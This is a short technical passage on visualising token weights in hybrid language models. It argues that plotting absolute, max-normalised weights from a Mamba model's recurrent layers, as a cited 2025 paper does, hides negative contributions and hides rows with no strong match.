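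A plot of every attention layer would still leave out this second lookup. One can also plot the recurrent layers, because the formula for their output gives each earlier token a weight. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) does this for a Mamba model, taking the absolute value of each weight and dividing each row by its largest entry. But these weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. In the plot, a value that the layer subtracts therefore looks the same as one that it adds, and a row in which nothing matched can look as dark as a row with a strong match.
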